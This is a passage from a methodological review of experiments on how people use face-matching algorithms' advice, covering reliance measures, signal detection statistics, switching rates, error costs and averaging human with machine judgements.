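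Carragher and Hancock instead varied the system's true accuracy and told people only that it would be right on "most" trials. One group got advice that was right on 92.9% of pairs, another got advice that was right on 54.8%, and a third got no advice. The researchers expected the first group to use the advice too little and the second to be misled by it.

People's accuracy rose from 74.3% to 81.2% with the good system, but barely changed with the bad one (76.0% to 75.0%) or with no system (77.8% to 76.6%). These results did not differ significantly from those of an otherwise identical experiment in which people were told the system's exact accuracy. Carragher and Hancock conclude that people can judge a system's accuracy to some degree without being told.

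A short calculation shows why the result with the bad system is surprising. Suppose that whenever the machine contradicts what a person would have answered, the person adopts its answer a fixed share *f* of the time. Each time they do so, they either gain a correct answer or lose one, and the overall change in accuracy is

*f* × (machine's accuracy − person's unaided accuracy).

With the good system, accuracy rose by 6.9 points and the machine was 18.6 points more accurate than the people, so *f* was about 0.37. With the same *f*, the bad system should have lowered accuracy by about 8 points, but accuracy fell by one point, about the same as in the group without advice.

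People must therefore have resisted the bad system's advice more, but they could have done so without forming any opinion of the system. Someone who changes an answer more readily when unsure of it will reject much of the bad advice simply because it contradicts what they can clearly see in the faces. A researcher could test which explanation is right by giving both groups the same pairs with the same advice at the end of the session. If people had learned that the bad system was poor, they would follow its advice less than the other group on those pairs too.

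The accuracy figure participants are given matters less than one might expect, at least over about 80 pairs. It could matter more with a highly accurate system, because people would see too few errors to judge the system by experience. Researchers should report exactly what they told participants, and debrief them afterwards if the figure was false.

Asking people how much they trust such systems is no substitute for measuring how much the systems help them. Mueller and colleagues gave 56 participants ten questions about their attitudes to AI, and the answers had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how much of the available improvement each person achieved. Kokje and colleagues cite a later study by Carragher and others in which people who were more inclined to trust automation benefited more. A sample of 56 is too small to rule out a modest link, so both findings may be right.

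### Advice at once or after a first answer

In most of these experiments, the advice appears together with the faces. Hua et al. and Mueller et al. instead asked participants for an answer first, then showed the advice and let them change their minds. The main benefit of this design is a direct record of when the advice changed someone's answer.

Having people decide before they see the machine's advice might also change how they use it. Kokje and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from other fields that people follow wrong advice less when they have already made up their own minds. They also report from recent work on face matching that the order has no significant effect on overall accuracy, but does affect how people rely on the advice and how confident they are. These findings are compatible, because people who have committed to an answer may resist good advice as well as bad. If the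 system is usually right, many small losses from resisting good advice could offset a few large gains from resisting bad advice.

A person who sees a pair again with the machine's advice also gets a second look at the faces, and could correct a mistake without the machine's help. Mueller and colleagues had no group that saw every pair twice without advice, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the second look. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the faces before the advice appeared. A control group that sees "offline" in place of the advice on the second look would solve it without removing the faces.

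The machine also has some influence on the first answers. By the fiftieth pair, a participant has seen the system's decisions on 49 others and may have adopted its tendencies. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment with decisions alone, the leaning towards "same" in people's first answers grew quickly, then levelled off about halfway through. Carragher and Hancock measured their baseline before giving any advice, which prevents this, but their participants became more willing to answer "same" in the second half even when they had no machine to follow. Only the comparison group showed that the advice had not caused this shift.

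The right order also depends on the job the experiment is meant to represent. An officer watching e-gates normally learns the system's decision before looking closely at the traveller, so an experiment about that officer should show the advice at once. Asking for a first answer suits a study of whether an agency should change its procedure so that staff decide before they see the result. That study would also need to record how long people take, because the extra decision adds time at a busy border, which accuracy figures don't measure.

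## Measuring how far people rely on the advice

To measure how far people rely on a matching system, a researcher needs four results: people's accuracy without advice, their accuracy with it, the machine's own accuracy on the same pairs, and any change over the session in a control group that never sees advice.

| If this is missing | The researcher can't tell |
|---|---|
| People without advice | Whether people would have made the same errors anyway |
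| People with advice | Whether people make use of what the machine offers |
| The machine alone | Whether the person adds anything to it |
| A control group | Whether a change came from the advice or from practice, tiredness or a drift in how people answer |

### What goes wrong without a baseline or a control group

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 80 people judge 160 pairs of faces with help from FaceNet. For half the pairs, FaceNet's prediction appeared with the faces. For the other half, people could press a key to see it, which they did about 27% of the time. Advice was available for every pair, so the experiment had no true unaided baseline.

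When the prediction was always on screen, the odds of a correct answer were 0.10 times as high for pairs the system got wrong as for pairs it got right. Bad advice explains only part of this gap. When people chose not to see the prediction, their odds were still only about 0.27 times as high on the pairs the system got wrong (0.10 × 2.71, from the paper's statistical model). On the logarithmic scale that such models use, more than half of the gap was there without any advice on screen, probably because FaceNet's errors fell on pairs that people also find hard.

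Even those trials are a poor substitute for a baseline, because people chose when to ask for advice and presumably didn't ask about pairs they felt sure of. The same problem affects another of the paper's results, that people agreed with advice more when they had requested it. Someone who asks for advice is probably unsure, and might have followed it just as readily if it had been shown from the start.

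A control group matters even when there is a baseline. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, the average criterion fell from 0.36 in the first half to 0.20 in the second. Without the control group, this drop could have been mistaken for an effect of the advice.

The control group also accounts for most of the apparent difference between the effects of the two kinds of wrong advice in the first experiment. When the system wrongly labelled match pairs "different", accuracy on those pairs was 5 points lower than at baseline. When it wrongly labelled mismatch pairs "same", accuracy was 15 points lower. Without the control group, these results would look like strong support for Fysh and Bindemann's view that people are worse at noticing wrongly accepted impostors. But the control group, which received no advice, improved by 5 points on the same match pairs and got 3 points worse on the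 same mismatch pairs. After subtracting those changes, the harm is about 10 points for match pairs and 12 for mismatch pairs. Neither figure is precise, because the experiment had only two error pairs of each kind.

### Sensitivity, criterion and area under the curve

Overall accuracy depends on both sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c). *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* explains that signal detection theory assumes each pair produces an impression of similarity, and that a person answers "same" when the impression is stronger than their personal cut-off. d′ is the distance between the typical impressions from match and mismatch pairs, and c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. As before, d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], where H and F are the shares of match and mismatch pairs called "same".

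The simulated system in Carragher and Hancock's first experiment was right on 41 of 42 match pairs and 41 of 42 mismatch pairs. H is therefore 41/42, or 0.976, and F is 1/42, or 0.024. The z values are 1.981 and −1.981, so

d′ = 1.981 − (−1.981) = 2 × 1.981 = 3.96 and c = −½ (1.981 − 1.981) = 0.

The criterion is zero because the system makes the two kinds of error equally often. If both errors had fallen on match pairs, the system would have got 40 of 42 match pairs and all 42 mismatch pairs right, and its accuracy would still be 97.6%. Replacing the zero in F with half an error in 42 would then give a d′ of 3.93 and a criterion of 0.30, a clear leaning towards "different" that the accuracy figure does not show.

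The same change in accuracy can correspond to different changes in d′. Carragher and Hancock's 92.9% system had a d′ of 2.93, so a drop of less than five points in accuracy lowered the machine's d′ by 1.03. People in the first experiment gained eight points with advice, from 75.5% to 83.5%, but their d′ rose by only 0.67. Two groups that start from different levels can therefore rank differently on the two measures, which is a good reason to report both.

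In these experiments, aided d′ measures the person and the machine together, so a higher d′ with advice doesn't mean that people are seeing the faces better. Someone who ignored the faces and copied the "Computer says" line would score 3.96.

Researchers can calculate the area under the curve (AUC) when people rate their certainty instead of just answering "same" or "different". They treat each point on the scale in turn as the cut-off, plot H against F for each one, and measure the area under the resulting curve. The AUC also equals the proportion of comparisons between a match pair and a mismatch pair in which the match pair has the higher rating, with ties counting as half. If three match pairs get ratings of 6, 5 and 3 and three mismatch pairs get 4, 2 and 1, the match pair has the higher rating in eight of the nine comparisons, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

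AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it can compare people and machines even though they score similarity in different units. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* used it to compare them on a 20-item professional test. Novices scored 76.2%, face recognition networks 87.6% and forensic examiners 91.0%, although the difference between examiners and networks was not statistically significant.

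However, AUC does not measure where people set the threshold between "same" and "different". A person who rated every match pair "definitely same" and every mismatch pair "guess same" would have a perfect AUC but would accept every impostor. A study of identity checks therefore needs the error rates as well.

### When a person improves on the machine

Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *f* the share of pairs that people get right when the advice is right, and *r* the share they get right when it is wrong. Out of every 100 pairs, 100*a* come with right advice, and people answer a fraction *f* of those correctly. The remaining 100(1 − *a*) come with wrong advice, and people answer a fraction *r* of those correctly. Their aided accuracy *T* is therefore

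*T* = *a*·*f* + (1 − *a*)·*r*.

Someone who copies every decision has an *f* of 1 and an *r* of 0, which makes *T* equal to *a*. To see when a person does better than that, subtract *a* from both sides:

*T* − *a* = (1 − *a*)·*r* − *a*·(1 − *f*).

The first term on the right is what the person gains by catching the machine's errors, and the second is what they lose by overruling its correct decisions. The person does better than the machine only if (1 − *a*)·*r* is greater than *a*·(1 − *f*).

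This test is hard to pass when the machine is accurate, because there are so many correct decisions a person could wrongly overrule. At 97.6% accuracy, the machine gets 82 of 84 pairs right. A person who catches both errors but overrules two of the 82 correct decisions, or 2.4% of them, only matches the machine's score. If they overrule three, they score lower than if they had copied it.

| Machine's accuracy | Correct decisions per error | Share of correct decisions a person can overrule and still break even, if they catch every error | The same, if they catch half |
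|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| 92.3% | 12 | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 97.6% | 41 | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

Aided accuracy alone doesn't show which mistakes people are making. Suppose the machine is right on 90 of 100 pairs. One person misses all ten errors and overrules ten correct decisions. Another catches eight of the ten errors and overrules 18 correct decisions. Both score 80%, but training that made people more sceptical might help the first and would probably harm the second. Researchers should always report *f* and *r* separately.

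Nor is 1 − *r*, the share of errors that people let through, a measure of over-reliance, since it includes ordinary mistakes. If 60% of people would judge the error pairs correctly without advice and 40% do so with wrong advice, the advice accounts for only 20 of the 60 points of failure. Writing *f*₀ and *r*₀ for people's accuracy on the same two groups of pairs without advice, the total effect of the advice is

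*a*·(*f* − *f*₀) − (1 − *a*)·(*r*₀ − *r*).

An agency needs *r* to know how many impostors get through, but showing that the machine misled people requires *r*₀ − *r*, which can be calculated only if someone has judged the same pairs unaided.

Matching the machine's accuracy is also a low standard for a team. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* uses the term "collaborative accuracy gain" for a team that outperforms both the person and the algorithm. In the standard theory, if the two make independent errors and their evidence is combined ideally, the team's d′ is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. A person with a d′ of 1.67 and a machine with a d′ of 3.96 would together reach 4.30. With no bias toward answering "match" or "mismatch", the error rate would fall from 2.4% for the machine alone to 1.6% for the team.

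That is the best possible result, and it requires the machine to pass on its full evidence, not just "same" or "different". *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) compared the aided participants in Carragher and Hancock's experiments with statistical models of joint decisions, ranging from efficient to inefficient. The participants' performance was closest to that of the least efficient models.

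### Why switching rates mislead

A more direct measure of reliance is how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice. Experiments with separate aided and unaided sets can't measure this, because each person judges different faces in each set.

An honours thesis by Hua, *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), tested whether asking people for an answer before they see the advice changes the result. It compared 74 people who answered each pair twice with 74 from another study who had judged separate sets of pairs. The two groups performed similarly with advice. When the advice was wrong, they got 64.5% and 68.2% of pairs right, respectively. People were not randomly assigned to the groups, and the system made only four errors, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect.

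Counts from two-answer experiments are easy to misread. In their time-pressure experiment, Hua and colleagues found that people switched to the machine's answer in 1,513 of 9,288 trials (16.3%) when its advice was right and in 138 of 774 trials (17.8%) when it was wrong. The similar rates make it look as if people followed good and bad advice equally often and couldn't tell them apart.

But those totals include trials on which the person already agreed with the machine and had nothing to switch to. People who are usually right disagree with wrong advice more often than with right advice, so they have more chances to switch to a wrong answer. Suppose they get 75% of pairs right on their own and adopt the machine's answer in 40% of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong. When the advice is right, they disagree with it on 25% of trials and switch on 10%. When it is wrong, they disagree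 on 75% and switch on 30%. The totals make them seem three times as willing to follow wrong advice, even though they treat both kinds the same way.

The proper denominator is the number of disagreements. Hua and colleagues do not report rates on that basis, but arithmetic on their published figures gives an approximation:

1. With wrong advice, people disagree with the machine only when their first answer is right. The percentage fall in the number of right answers is therefore the switching rate, apart from a few people who may have switched the other way. The falls were 44.4%, 45.3% and 31.1% at the three viewing times, which average about 40%.
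2. If 138 switches are 40% of the disagreements, there were about 345 disagreements. People's first answers were therefore right on about 45% of these 774 trials.
3. First answers were right on 65.3% of all 10,062 trials, or about 6,570. Subtracting 345 leaves about 6,225 right first answers among the 9,288 trials with right advice, or 67%.
4. The other 3,063 or so were disagreements. People switched on 1,513 of them, or about 49%.

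| | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Switches as a share of all trials | 16.3% | 17.8% |
| First answers that were right (estimate) | 67% | 45% |
| Switches as a share of disagreements (estimate) | 49% | 40% |

People adopted the machine's answer somewhat more often when it was right, but this doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad. There were only six pairs that the machine got wrong, and they were much harder than the rest; people's first answers on them were worse than guessing. People were also less sure of their first answers when those answers were wrong, so they may have switched more readily without judging the machine at all. Varying which pairs come with wrong advice from one participant to the next would make the comparison fairer.

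The choice of denominator also affects what the experiment shows about confidence. Hua and colleagues found that people switched most when they had only guessed. The next table recalculates their rates for correct advice. It gives ranges because the paper does not show how many wrong first answers at each confidence level were on the error pairs.

| First answer | Switches as a share of trials | Switches as a share of disagreements (estimate) |
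|---|---|---|
| "Guess" | 30% | 64–73% |
| "Probably" | 16% | 40–49% |
| "Definitely" | 7% | 24–31% |

The direction is the same, but confident people were far less stubborn than the original figures suggest. They rarely switched, partly because they were more often right and so the machine's advice differed from their answers less often. When correct advice contradicted a "definitely" answer, they switched about a quarter of the time or slightly more.

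In the first experiment of *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use*, the misleading gap was wider. People switched to the machine's answer on 9.8% of trials with right advice and 14.2% with wrong advice, but they could switch only when their first answer differed from the machine's. Their final accuracy implies that their first answers were right on 78% of the trials with wrong advice, so they switched in about 18% of those disagreements. To switch no more often when they disagreed with right advice, they would have had to get more than half of the pairs with right advice wrong at first, which is hardly credible on a test where people usually get about three-quarters right.

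The thesis also gives a rough idea of how often people change their answers for reasons unrelated to the advice. Participants switched away from an answer that the machine had just confirmed on only about 0.5% of trials. This suggests that most switches were responses to the advice, though people whose answer has just been confirmed have little reason to reconsider. A control group that answers twice without advice would show how often people switch on their own.

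Kokje and colleagues measured simple agreement, the share of answers that matched the system's advice. This measure has the same fault as the raw switching rate. If a person gets 80% of pairs right, the system gets 92.5% right and their errors are independent, the two will agree on 75.5% of pairs even if the person never sees the system's answer. An agreement rate of 80% could therefore reflect very little reliance. The measure is still useful for comparing two displays if people judge the same pairs under both.

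### What each error costs

Overall accuracy gives equal weight to stopping a genuine traveller and letting an impostor through, but few organisations would. The Frontex limits for automated gates, for instance, are fifty times stricter on false matches than on false non-matches.

A single error rate also doesn't show who is harmed by the errors. Kokje and colleagues, in their paper on design factors, calculate that a 2% error rate at Heathrow Airport, which had about 235,000 international passengers a day in July 2023, would mean 4,700 people falsely identified daily. If impostors are as rare as researchers suspect, nearly all of the 4,700 would be genuine travellers facing a delay. A system with the same 2% error rate could also miss every impostor.

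An invented example shows how much the weighting matters. Of 10,000 travellers, ten are impostors. The machine alone makes fewer errors overall. An officer advised by the machine catches more impostors but stops more genuine travellers. Stopping a genuine traveller costs £10.

| | Machine alone | Officer with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine travellers stopped, of 9,990 | 20 | 100 |
| Impostors let through, of 10 | 4 | 1 |
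| Overall accuracy | 99.76% | 98.99% |
| Total cost if each missed impostor costs £100 | £600 | £1,100 |
| Total cost if each missed impostor costs £1,000 | £4,200 | £2,000 |

The machine is more accurate overall. The officer catches three more impostors but wrongly stops 80 more genuine travellers, so the officer is better only if missing one impostor does more harm than about 27 wrongful stops.

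The ranking of the machine and the officer can also reverse even when all errors count equally, because the experiment uses a different mismatch frequency from the checkpoint. If the same error rates held in a test in which half the pairs were mismatches, the machine would score 79.9% and the officer 94.5%. A researcher who reported only those two figures would recommend the officer, even though the officer would make four times as many errors as the machine at the checkpoint.

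Researchers seldom know how serious it is to accept an impostor, but they can report the error rates for match and mismatch pairs separately, both for people with advice and for the machine alone. They can also state how serious one kind of error must be relative to the other for the better choice to switch between advised people and the machine. An agency can then apply its own judgment of how serious each error is and its own estimate of how many impostors it sees.

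## Comparing people with advice to the machine alone

If the goal is overall accuracy, having a person review a machine's decisions is worthwhile only if the two together make fewer mistakes than the machine alone. None of the groups in Carragher and Hancock's experiments outperformed a good system this way. Its advice made people considerably more accurate, but they would have been more accurate still if they had always followed it.

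### Three experiments with simulated systems

In each experiment, participants judged 84 pairs alone and then 84 more with advice, except for a control group that never saw advice. The simulated system made two errors in experiment 1a. In experiment 2a, one group's system made six errors and another's made 38. Both systems in experiment 3 made eight errors, but one erred on the pairs earlier participants had found easiest and the other on the pairs they had found hardest.

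| Simulated system | People | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with advice | System's accuracy | Aided people minus system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: two errors | 53 | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% | −14.1 points |
| 2a: six errors | 45 | 76.6% | 84.0% | 92.9% | −8.8 points |
| 2a: 38 errors | 46 | 73.9% | 73.6% | 54.8% | +18.8 points |
| 3: eight errors on easy pairs | 38 | 75.3% | 82.9% | 90.5% | −7.6 points |
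| 3: eight errors on hard pairs | 47 | 76.5% | 83.1% | 90.5% | −7.4 points |

Accuracy in the control groups changed by about one point at most, so practice can't explain the gains. People using each of the four good systems reached about 83 or 84% accuracy. The systems' own accuracy ranged from 90.5 to 97.6%, so a more accurate system mostly widened the gap between the system and the people using it.

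The system with 38 errors did not measurably reduce people's accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 2.0, so a small loss is possible. People with this system's advice scored far above the system alone, but a team succeeds only if it beats the better of its members, and people did just as well without the advice.

Still, people lost remarkably little accuracy. Working alone, they were wrong on about 26% of pairs. If the system's errors were unrelated to theirs, they would have disagreed with its right answers on about 14% of trials and with its wrong answers on about 33%. To break even, they had to ignore the system or, when they disagreed with it, adopt its right answers at more than twice the rate of its wrong ones. Participants knew that the system was right only 54.8% of the time, which was a good reason to ignore it. But people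 also avoided harm in the companion experiment, which did not disclose the system's accuracy.

### When the machine makes obvious errors

Experiment 3 gave people their best chance of beating the machine. A perfect reviewer could have added 9.5 points to the machine's score, compared with 2.4 in experiment 1a. The machine's eight errors were on easy pairs, each of which 89 to 99% of earlier participants had judged correctly, with an average of about 96%. If people had kept that accuracy on the eight errors and followed the machine on everything else, they would have scored 99.6%. With the same accuracy on the errors, they could have overruled one in ten of the machine's correct decisions and still matched its score.

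Carragher and Hancock predicted that this group would beat its system, but the group was 7.6 points less accurate. The difference was less clear in sensitivity (d′), where people averaged 2.27 and the system scored 2.62. The Bayesian analysis favoured a real difference by only about three to one. A few excellent scorers can pull up an average d′, because the measure rises steeply near a perfect score.

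The group whose system erred on hard pairs improved by about the same amount. This is surprising, since the other group received correct advice on all the hardest pairs, where people most need it. One possible reason is that the other group saw its system make obvious errors, such as confusing two plainly different faces, and so trusted it less on difficult pairs. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, cite earlier research on automation suggesting that people who see a system make obvious errors may distrust its other decisions too. The experiment didn't measure trust, so this explanation is a guess.

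### How much accuracy overruling cost

The formula for aided accuracy shows where the people in experiment 1a lost ground. As before, *T* is their aided accuracy, *a* the machine's accuracy, and *f* and *r* the shares of pairs they got right after right and wrong advice. The accuracy they lost by overruling correct decisions is

*a*·(1 − *f*) = (*a* − *T*) + (1 − *a*)·*r* = 0.141 + 0.024·*r*.

Because *r* must lie between 0 and 1, overruling correct decisions lowered accuracy by between 14.1 and 16.5 points. Accepting the machine's errors could lower it by at most 2.4 points, because the machine made only two. The average participant answered about 14 of the 84 pairs incorrectly, with at most two of these wrong answers coming from accepting an error and at least 12 from rejecting a correct decision.

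Participants therefore overruled between 14 and 17% of the system's correct decisions. Even someone who corrected both of the system's errors would be less accurate than the system alone if they overruled more than 2.4% of its correct decisions.

"Overruling" may suggest more deliberation than there was. The advice appeared together with the faces, so the experiment can't show whether a participant weighed and rejected it or hardly looked at it. Participants were also asked to give their own decision and correct the system when they thought it was wrong, which may have encouraged disagreement. They received a flat £2.50 whatever their score. Kokje and colleagues cite face-matching studies without AI in which people made fewer errors when errors had consequences. A version of experiment 1a that paid for each right answer would show how much of the 14-point loss comes from lack of motivation.

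### Why the same people also relied too much

People in experiment 1a rejected one in seven of the system's correct decisions, but they also relied on it too much, following its wrong advice on some pairs. Their accuracy on the pairs it labelled wrongly fell by about 10 points for match pairs and 12 for mismatch pairs, after allowing for the control group.

One fixed habit is enough to make people both overrule correct advice and follow wrong advice. Suppose they adopt the machine's answer in 36% of disagreements, whatever the pair, a rate that accounts for the rise in accuracy from 75.5% to 83.5%. Working alone, they would get about 25% of pairs wrong. When the advice is right, they correct 36% of these errors and keep the rest, so they overrule about 16% of the machine's correct decisions. When the advice is wrong, they give up 36% of the answers they would have got right, and their accuracy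 falls by about 27 points. The measured fall was smaller, perhaps because people were more confident on those pairs, or perhaps by chance.

The system labelled only four pairs wrongly across the two halves of the test, and about 26 people judged each of these pairs with the wrong label. With so few people, accuracy on a pair can easily change by ten points or more by chance. Accuracy fell on three of the four pairs and rose slightly on the other. It also fell by 17 points on one correctly labelled pair, more than on all but one of the wrongly labelled pairs.

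Experiment 3 provides firmer evidence of over-reliance. Each of its two systems mislabelled 16 pairs across the two halves, and other participants saw the same pairs with correct labels. Accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with wrong ones, but changed by less than three points in the control group. The effect was larger on hard pairs, but wrong labels also lowered accuracy on easy ones, so people were worse at catching the obvious errors that a reviewer is most expected to catch.

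Telling people to trust the system more, or less, would therefore reduce one fault and worsen the other. If the system is 97.6% accurate, more trust would raise the overall score, because the system makes 41 correct decisions for every error. But people would also catch fewer of the errors.

### Individuals who beat the machine

Group averages could hide some people who use advice very well. In the first experiment by Kokje and colleagues, each of 94 participants judged 48 pairs in each of four conditions. The researchers counted how many participants were more accurate than the AI, whose accuracy averaged 92.7% across the four blocks of pairs.

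| Condition | People who beat the AI |
|---|---|
| No advice | 30 of 94 |
| Advice labelled 95% accurate | 30 of 94 |
| Advice labelled 70% accurate | 31 of 94 |
| Advice with accuracy unstated | 40 of 94 |

The first row matters most because it shows that nearly a third of participants beat the AI without seeing its advice, so their success can't be evidence of good teamwork. The same number beat it with advice labelled 95% accurate, even though that advice raised average accuracy.

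Luck also has a large effect on scores over 48 pairs. To beat an AI that is 92.7% accurate, a participant needs at least 45 right answers. The next table shows how often people of different abilities would reach that score if every pair were equally hard for them.

| Person's true accuracy | Chance of 45 or more right out of 48 | Expected number in a group of 94 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 6% | 5 |
| 90% | 28% | 26 |
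| 95% | 78% | 74 |

In a group of 94 people who were all 90% accurate, slightly worse than the AI, about 26 would appear to beat it by luck. That would fall to about 19 if each person had to beat the AI's score on the same block, because the AI made only three errors in two of the blocks, and beating it there would take 46 right answers. A person who is truly 95% accurate would also fail to beat the AI about a fifth of the time by chance.

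Ten more people beat the AI when its accuracy was unstated than when it was labelled 95% accurate, but this is weak evidence for hiding a system's accuracy. Average performance was almost the same in both conditions, so the difference probably comes from people who scored just above or below the cut-off. A better test would check whether the people who beat the AI in one block do so again in the next.

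The third experiment by Kokje and colleagues suggests that some people are more accurate than this AI, which was correct 92.5% of the time. Each of the 75 participants judged 80 pairs per condition, which leaves less room for luck. When shown only the AI's decisions, 26 people beat it, and when also shown its scores, 33 did. If everyone had a true accuracy of 90%, about 13 would be expected to beat it in each condition. But every participant had advice in both conditions, so the experiment can't show whether those who beat the AI needed it.

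Their second experiment shows that such counts can mislead when mismatches are rare. Of 78 people, 13 beat the AI when half the pairs were mismatches, 26 when 10% were, and 29 when 5% were. In the 5% block, only two of the 40 pairs were mismatches, and the AI made three errors. Someone who answered "same" every time would have accepted both mismatches but still scored 95%, beating the AI's 92.5%.

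The stronger evidence comes from Carragher and colleagues, who tested 160 people with and without advice from a simulated system that was 95% accurate. With the advice, participants were again less accurate than the system on average, but a small number got every pair right. Kokje and colleagues note that the participants in that study who equalled or beat the system had also been more accurate than the others without its advice. This makes pure luck a less likely explanation and suggests that the ability to match faces matters at least as much as skill in using advice.

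People's attitudes to computers may also affect how much they gain from advice. Carragher and colleagues reanalysed data from 101 people in the earlier experiments with a 97.6% accurate system. Those who said they would prefer a computer's help to a person's had gained 12.9 percentage points from the advice, while those who preferred a person's help had gained 5.6. However, they were asked at the end, so they may have preferred the computer because it had helped them. Adding even the larger gain to the overall starting average of 75.8% gives only 88.7%, well below the system's own score.

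### Averaging independent judgements

A different approach, called fusion, averages the person's rating of a pair with the machine's rescaled score, without showing the person the machine's result.

The best-known test of the idea is Phillips, Yates and colleagues' *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018). They showed 20 difficult pairs, 12 matches and eight mismatches, to 57 forensic facial examiners, 30 facial reviewers, 13 super-recognisers, 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students. All 184 people rated each pair on a seven-point scale. Examiners write reports for courts, while reviewers make quicker decisions, for instance on visa applications, according to UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), an account by members of the team at the University of New South Wales. The fingerprint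 examiners had forensic training, but not with faces.

Carragher and Hancock cite the study as evidence that combining people's judgements with an algorithm's can be more accurate than either alone. In 2025, Phillips and colleagues reanalysed both the study's data, using the most accurate of its four networks, and the results of the 84-pair test described earlier. The figures below are average areas under the curve (AUC).

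| Who decides | 84-pair test | 20-pair test |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Every person averaged with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| People close to the machine's accuracy averaged with it, machine alone otherwise | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Two people averaged, paired at random | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| Two people averaged, best possible pairing | 0.973 | 0.961 |

Averaging every participant's judgments with the machine's helped on one test, but on the 20-pair test it produced a mean score below the machine's. The median combination on that test scored 0.969, above the machine, so at least half of the participants improved on the machine when combined with it, while some poor performers lowered the mean. Using the machine alone in place of those people's combinations brought the mean back up.

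These gains are less impressive than they look, because 12 match pairs and eight mismatch pairs allow only 96 comparisons between a match and a mismatch. The machine's AUC of 0.958 corresponds to ordering 92 of them correctly, and the median combination's 0.969 corresponds to 93. The selective method beat the machine by about one and a half comparisons on average. A different set of 20 pairs could easily change the result.

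The rule for deciding whom to include doesn't transfer easily either. The largest AUC gap at which people still helped the machine was 0.092 on the 84-pair test but 0.188 on the 20-pair test, where Phillips and colleagues again chose the value that worked best on the same data. They also chose the best pairs of people after seeing their results. An agency would have to measure its staff's ability on one set of faces and check the rule on another.

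Knoche and Rigoll tried a method that needs less human input, using the machine's answer unless its confidence fell below a set level. The method then used the person's answer, but only if the person's confidence was high enough and exceeded the machine's. They applied it to three face recognition models and four collections of 6,000 pairs. The gains ranged from zero to 2.35 percentage points.

The largest gain came from the model that was worst at matching masked faces. Its accuracy rose from 73.5% to 75.9%, or about 141 more correct answers, but this took 1,871 human decisions. With another model, tested on photographs taken at different ages, 187 human decisions produced no gain. The researchers set the certainty levels by trying out values, apparently on the same data, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic too.

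In 2026, Kokje and colleagues found that people who saw the machine's decision did not, as a group, beat the machine alone in any of three experiments. The 2025 reanalysis did find a gain over the machine, but its participants never saw the machine's answers.

### Why averaging can gain where review does not

Averaging keeps information that a reviewer doesn't receive or doesn't use. Suppose the scale runs from 1 (certainly different people) to 7 (certainly the same person), with 4 as the dividing line.

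| Pair | Person's rating | Machine's rating | Average | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 2 | 4.8 | 3.4 | "Different", which is right |
| One person | 3 | 6.6 | 4.8 | "Same", which is right |

In both cases the person alone would answer "different" and the machine alone would give "same". The average gets both right, because the person is more confident than the machine on the first pair and the machine is much more confident than the person on the second. A reviewer who saw only "Computer says: same" would get the same advice on both pairs, with no sign of when to trust it. Displaying a score could help, but the reviewer would still have to weigh it against their own impression, and experiments with scores have found little benefit.

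A second advantage is independence, because a person who has not seen the label can't copy its errors. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* concluded that the way labels influence people's judgements probably limits the whole system's performance. People and machines also seem to reach their answers differently. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that examiners work slowly and carefully, that super-recognisers are fast, confident and inclined to answer "same", and that networks differ from both. If their errors differ as well, each can correct some of the other's.

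Averaging also fixes how much weight the machine gets. In the standard theory, if the two make independent errors and their ratings have equal spread, the combined sensitivity is

*d′*(team) = (*d′*(person) + *d′*(machine)) / √2.

The formula divides by √2 because both the person and the machine add noise to the average. The team does better than the machine only if the person's d′ is more than about 41% (√2 − 1) of the machine's, so a person who is clearly worse than the machine can still help it, but a very poor one does harm. On the 20-pair test, the formula predicts that people with an AUC above about 0.76 would help, close to the 0.77 that Phillips and colleagues found. On the 84-pair test, it predicts 0.75, but the actual threshold was 0.855, possibly because many of the same pairs were hard for both people and the machine.

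In experiment 1a, average d′ was 1.67 for people alone and 3.96 for the machine. If their errors were uncorrelated, averaging their judgments would give 3.98, almost no gain over the machine. But people who reviewed the machine's decisions reached only 2.34. Even if the errors had a correlation of 0.4, averaging would give about 3.4. On this calculation, averaging helps mainly by preventing people from discarding most of the information the machine provides, and any gain over the machine alone is much smaller.

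This is a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes that the machine supplies graded evidence as good as its decisions and that people would be as accurate at rating faces as they are at judging them. The fusion studies also included many professionals, whereas the review experiments used members of the public. A direct comparison would randomly assign people to review a machine's decisions or to rate the same pairs independently, then compare both groups with the machine. Carragher and Hancock call for research on whether fusion would produce the gains missing from their own experiments.

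### What averaging leaves unsolved

Averaging works least well on the errors that people are there to catch. Kokje and colleagues point out that even good algorithms sometimes match two people of different sexes or ethnicities. If the machine rates such a pair 7 and a person rates it 1, the average is 4, which is on the dividing line even though the person is certain. If the person is too inaccurate to qualify for averaging, the selective rule drops their rating and uses the machine's. Knoche and Rigoll's method has a related weakness, because it uses human judgments only when the machine's confidence is low and so can't correct a confident error.

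Carragher and Hancock say any system based on fusion would still need a way for people to flag gross errors. This would bring back part of the original problem, since people who can stop a decision will sometimes stop correct ones. The flag would have to be reserved for obvious errors, and the agency would have to count how often people used it wrongly.

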